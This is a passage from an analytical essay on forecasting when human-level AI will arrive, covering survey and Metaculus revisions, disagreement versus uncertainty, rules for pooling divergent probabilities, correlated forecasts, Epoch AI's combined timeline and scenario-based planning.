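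The economy is a poor gauge of how capable AI has become. Growth and employment stayed close to normal in the same months that AI solved problems researchers had expected to remain unsolved for decades. AI revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected, but this increase was hard to see in national output. Even $100 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic equals less than half of one per cent of American GDP.

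### From benchmarks to human-level AI

If forecasters keep underestimating how well AI will score on tests, they may also be predicting human-level AI too late. How much earlier their dates should be depends on how closely they think test scores track progress toward human-level AI.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, or odds of 1 to 4. AI then achieves its 2026 scores, which this person thinks were 90% likely if AGI will arrive by 2035. If the scores were 60% likely even if AGI will not arrive by then, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 and the probability becomes 27%. If the scores were only 10% likely in that case, the odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 69%.

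The mathematics results show how hard it is to choose between these numbers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to take 17 years to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, 24 years to reach HLMI, and 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. They seem to have assumed that only a machine with at least human-level intelligence could produce a great proof. AI then produced one while still failing at much ordinary work, including the real tasks from Epoch AI's staff on which Hong tested the latest models. Either HLMI is much closer than the researchers thought, or famous proofs require less general ability than they assumed, or both.

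Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticises the second explanation. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said it was time to panic if AI solved the Millennium Prize Problems. He compares people who now choose a new test each time AI passes the old one to players in a shell game. The complaint is fair when somebody named a test in advance and then ignored the result. But people can also learn from a result that the test measured less than they had thought. One way to tell the difference is to ask what the person would now accept as evidence, and whether they will commit to it in advance.

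Most of these tests also have checkable answers. Researchers have fewer good measures of whether an AI can run a long project with unclear goals, and the 2016 survey's respondents overestimated progress in robotics. The forecasters' recent errors are therefore a stronger reason to expect an early Superhuman AI Researcher than early full automation of labour, since only full automation requires robots.

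## What does the spread imply about reliability, and can the forecasts be combined?

Very few predictions about human-level AI can be scored yet, but we can already infer something about forecasters' reliability from how much they disagree. Suppose one group gives an event a 70% chance of happening by 2030 and another gives it 5%. Across all the questions on which the two groups give those numbers, the share of events that happen can't match both forecasts. The two groups' errors must add up to at least 65 percentage points, so at least one group is off by 32.5 points or more.

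Two well-calibrated people can give different forecasts on the same question because one knows something the other doesn't. This explanation is weaker if they have read each other's reasons and kept their forecasts, as many AI forecasters have done.

The spread doesn't show which group is wrong, and the true share could lie between the two figures or outside them. The outcome in 2030 will favour the first group by 14 to 1 (0.70/0.05) if the event happens, but the second by only about 3 to 1 (0.95/0.30) if it doesn't.

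Two actual forecasts come close to this situation. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP counts AGI as having arrived only once it is also on sale and most panelists agree that it exists, but these conditions would have to delay the date by more than a decade to reconcile the two forecasts.

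### Disagreement and uncertainty

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separated how much economists disagree about growth from how unsure each of them is, and the same can be done for dates. If forecaster i expects arrival in year μᵢ on average, with a standard deviation of σᵢ, the curve that averages everyone's probabilities has

variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the mean of the expected years. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), which applies this formula to inflation surveys, calls the first term average individual uncertainty and the second disagreement.

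Suppose two forecasters expect AGI in 2030 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of five years. Averaging their probability distributions with equal weight gives a variance of 250, with 25 from the forecasters' own uncertainty and 225 from their disagreement. The combined standard deviation is about 16 years. It would be nearly the same if both forecasters expected 2045, each with a standard deviation of 16 years. Finding out who is right would remove most of the uncertainty in the first case, but it wouldn't help in the second because the forecasters already agree.

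Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models forecasters who agree more as everyone's information gets older by the same amount, even though each should become less certain. The model applies to a quantity that tends to return to a long-run average, and AI capability does not. Still, people who rely on the same outdated benchmark score could agree closely and all be wrong.

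### Do the forecasts drift predictably?

A coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, should not move in a predictable direction because, as in the calculation about cruxes, it is already the average of the probabilities that might follow. The rule doesn't apply to median dates. Take the forecaster from the start who gives AGI a 5% chance in every year from 2027. The median is 2040, and if 2027 passes without AGI, it moves to 2041. The probability of AGI by the end of 2040 falls from 51.2% to 48.7%, but there was also a 5% chance that it would jump to 100%, and

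0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 48.7% ≈ 51.2%

A large change is not in itself a failure either. If a coherent forecaster's probability ever reaches q, the event then has a probability q of happening. The starting probability p must therefore be at least q times the chance of reaching q, so

P(ever reaching q) ≤ p / q

AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. By Epoch AI's figures, the probability of HLMI by 2050 rose from 40% to slightly over 50%, and this change of roughly 11 percentage points looks much less dramatic than the 13-year shift. A coherent forecaster who starts at 40% could have up to a 78% chance (0.40/0.51) of reaching 51% at some point, though a smaller chance of doing so within about a year. Different groups of people also answered the two surveys.

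The contrast is greater for Metaculus. In October 2022, its forecasters had a median of about 2040 and gave AGI a 29% chance by 2030, according to Epoch AI. In February 2026, their median was 2033 and they gave a 25% chance by 2029, which suggests roughly 30% by 2030. The median moved about seven years earlier, while the probability for 2030 barely changed. Three years without AGI should have lowered that probability, but evidence of faster progress seems to have offset the drop.

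Metaculus's largest shift came earlier, when the median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022. If forecasters in 2020 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, coherent forecasting implies at most a 40% chance that their estimate would ever rise to 50%. The shift would then be surprising, but it wouldn't prove that the forecasts were incoherent.

The direction of the changes is more suspicious than their size. Metaculus's date moved earlier for most of five years, and other groups' dates also moved earlier. One explanation is that forecasters respond too slowly to evidence. If the evidence justifies 50% but a forecaster starts at 10% and closes only half the gap each year, the next three forecasts will be 30%, 40% and 45%, and each change is predictable. Todd admitted to something similar, often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

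The other explanation is that AI progress surprised people. A single discovery, such as how much language models improve with scale, can cause several revisions in the same direction, and five years is a short record. 80,000 Hours also notes that over the year to February 2026, Metaculus's date moved later by two years.

Slow learning seems to explain the AI researchers' forecasts better. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI's scores on tests. If this pattern continues, the dates from surveys are still too late, but anyone who corrects for it assumes that the next revision will also be to an earlier date.

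The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. Sarma and colleagues call the 2025 change a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. They are right that a coherent forecaster should sometimes move each way, but someone who changed dates at random would do the same. Every change since 2025 has been towards an earlier date, though Lifland and colleagues describe the August one as slight. A few more changes in that direction would suggest that these forecasters, too, are learning slowly.

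### Combining 70% and 5%

A reader who can't tell which group is right may want to combine (pool) their forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right pooling rule depends on what the numbers mean and how the sources are related. The table applies several rules to the pair of forecasts above.

| Rule | Result | A case in which it is correct |
|---|---|---|
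| Average of the probabilities | 37.5% | One group's assumptions hold, and each group is equally likely to be the one |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 26% | Both groups started from 50%, have independent evidence and exaggerate its strength by a factor of two |
| Multiplied odds, starting from 50% | 11% | Independent evidence, and both groups would have said 50% without it |
| Multiplied odds, starting from 20% | 33% | The same, but they would have said 20% |
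| Multiplied odds, starting from 5% | 70% | The same, but they would have said 5% |

The geometric mean uses odds of 7/3 for 70% and 1/19 for 5%:

√(7/3 × 1/19) ≈ 0.35, and 0.35 / 1.35 ≈ 26%

If the odds are multiplied, the shared starting point π has to be counted only once:

combined odds = 7/3 × 1/19 × (1 − π)/π

The starting point matters more than the choice between the two kinds of mean. If both groups would have given 5% before seeing any evidence, the evidence has not changed the second group's forecast, and the combined forecast is the first group's 70%. If both would have given 50%, the second group has strong evidence against the event, and the combined forecast is 11%. For human-level AI, people disagree about the starting point as much as about the evidence.

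Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, the average forecast always does at least as well as the mean of the individual scores. For example, if the event happens, the two groups score 0.09 and 0.90, a mean of 0.50, while their average forecast scores 0.39. Averaging is therefore a sensible choice for someone who would otherwise pick a group at random. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, warns that averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. Averaging works better when the individual forecasters are overconfident.

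The usual argument for the geometric mean of the odds treats the logarithm of the odds as a measure of the strength of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that, under this view, the geometric mean is the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is of average strength. It also raises the objection that separate pieces of evidence should perhaps be added rather than averaged.

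*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives another reason to use the geometric mean, which is that the result is the same whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both groups see evidence that triples the odds. The geometric mean gives 51% in either order. Averaging gives 51% if the groups update first, and 64% if someone averages their forecasts and then updates the average.

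The geometric mean of odds has a serious fault for timelines, related to an objection in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Suppose the first group gives AGI a 70% chance before 2030, 25% in 2030–50 and 5% after 2050, while the second gives 5%, 25% and 70%. Pooling each period separately gives 26%, 25% and 26%, which add up to only 77%. Pooling the cumulative probabilities instead gives 26% by 2030 and 74% by 2050. That leaves 48% for 2030–50, although both groups gave that period 25%.

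The geometric mean is also more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the average is. If the second group gave 0.1% instead of 5%, the average would fall only from 37.5% to 35%, but the geometric mean would fall from 26% to under 5%. This sensitivity is good if the extreme figure reflects strong evidence and bad if it reflects overconfidence. Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean to the AI researchers' answers because so many of the fitted curves are practically 0 or 1 in any given year. Capping the extreme values avoids the problem, but the result depends heavily on the cap.

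Some researchers go further and push the pooled forecast away from 50%, because people with different information know more together than any of them knows alone. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small push is more likely to help than to harm. A large push, such as squaring the pooled odds, turns 26% into 11%. AI timelines give less reason to do this because the forecasters share so much of their information. In a simulation by a commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, experts saw the same stream of evidence but stopped looking at different times. The geometric mean did better than averaging, and pushing the result further would have made no sense.

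### Weighting by track record

One could give more weight to groups that have forecast well, rather than weighting all groups equally. This would require many resolved questions that all the groups had answered, and some reason to think that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters.

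The weights depend heavily on a judgement about whether the 2022 tournament's four questions about AI models were independent. If they were, the results favoured the domain experts over the superforecasters by 65 to 1. If the four questions amounted to a single typical question, the ratio was about 2.8 to 1. If the group that gives 70% had the experts' record and the other group had the superforecasters', the weighted average would be 69% with the first ratio and 53% with the second. Both averages depend on the assumption that a group that forecasts benchmarks more accurately is also more reliable about AGI.

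### Why agreement across methods proves less than it seems

Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent and say their consistency "strengthens the signal". But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

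Forecasts of human-level AI often draw on one another. Davidson's base-rate report uses numbers from Cotra and Carlsmith, and several teams in the 2022 tournament cited Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project counted the views of some AI company researchers as modest evidence for early dates. Company spending is also commonly cited as evidence for early AGI, but it partly reflects the companies' own forecasts.

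If n forecasts have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones. If each is typically wrong by ten years, the average is wrong by about eight, compared with 4.5 if the errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of such forecasts would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

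The forecasters' revisions after ChatGPT's launch were responses to the same news, so they aren't independent of each other. All of the forecasters should have responded to the launch, and sharing information doesn't make them wrong.

### Epoch AI's combined timeline

In 2023 Epoch AI published a review that combined ten forecasts. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch AI averaged their weights.

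| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's base rates | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Rate of major insights in AI | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Computer emulation of a whole brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| **Models combined** | | 8% | 27% | 54% |
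| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Cotra's own forecast | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| **Judgements combined** | | 25% | 57% | 88% |

Epoch AI took a weighted average of the models' probabilities because each model starts from different assumptions, and it treated each weight as the chance that the model's assumptions are right. It combined the judgements using the geometric mean of odds, because the people making them had already taken many considerations into account. The combined medians were 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. Epoch AI did not merge the two results. Merging them would have counted some evidence twice, since Cotra and Karnofsky both drew on the models.

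Averaging is questionable even for the models, because they do not all forecast the same route to transformative AI. Brain emulation could succeed whether or not Cotra's route does. If the two had independent chances of 47% and 25% by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 60%, while their simple average is 36%. Emulation has a small weight in the average here, which limits the error.

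Epoch AI warns that the result is sensitive to the weights and even more so to the pooling rule, but for the models' 2050 figures in the table, the weights seem to matter more. Averaging those figures gives 29% and taking the geometric mean of odds gives 24%, while using different staff members' weights gives anywhere from 16% to 41%. These figures differ slightly from the published 27% because Epoch AI averaged fitted curves. The inputs are well out of date, but a newer version would require the same choices.

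### Planning with scenarios or probabilities

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially neglected ones, rather than average forecasts or plan around a single date. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. An average can hide the need for such preparation. In the example, nobody believes the average of 37.5%, and a plan designed for a moderate pace might not suit the future that either group expects.

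Sarma and colleagues favour investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. They would base safety measures on the shorter plausible timelines but let help for workers wait until effects on jobs are observed, provided that governments build the programmes in advance. They also want triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help. These triggers wouldn't set off automatic responses, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

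This is sensible advice for institutions that have neglected the possibility of early AGI, but scenarios can't replace probabilities. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that the risk of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of precaution. A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario, which depends on how likely it thinks each one is.

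A planner can often act without settling which pooling rule is best. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2030. It is worth buying if the probability of AGI by then is above 10%, and both the average and the geometric mean are well above that. If it would prevent only $3 billion of damage, the threshold is 33%, and the decision depends on which rule is used. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts expected an aeroplane to explode, their lack of consensus would be no reason to board.

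Explicit probabilities also let others check a forecast later, which they can't do if a planner says only that early AGI is "plausible". Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the probability curve instead of one median year.
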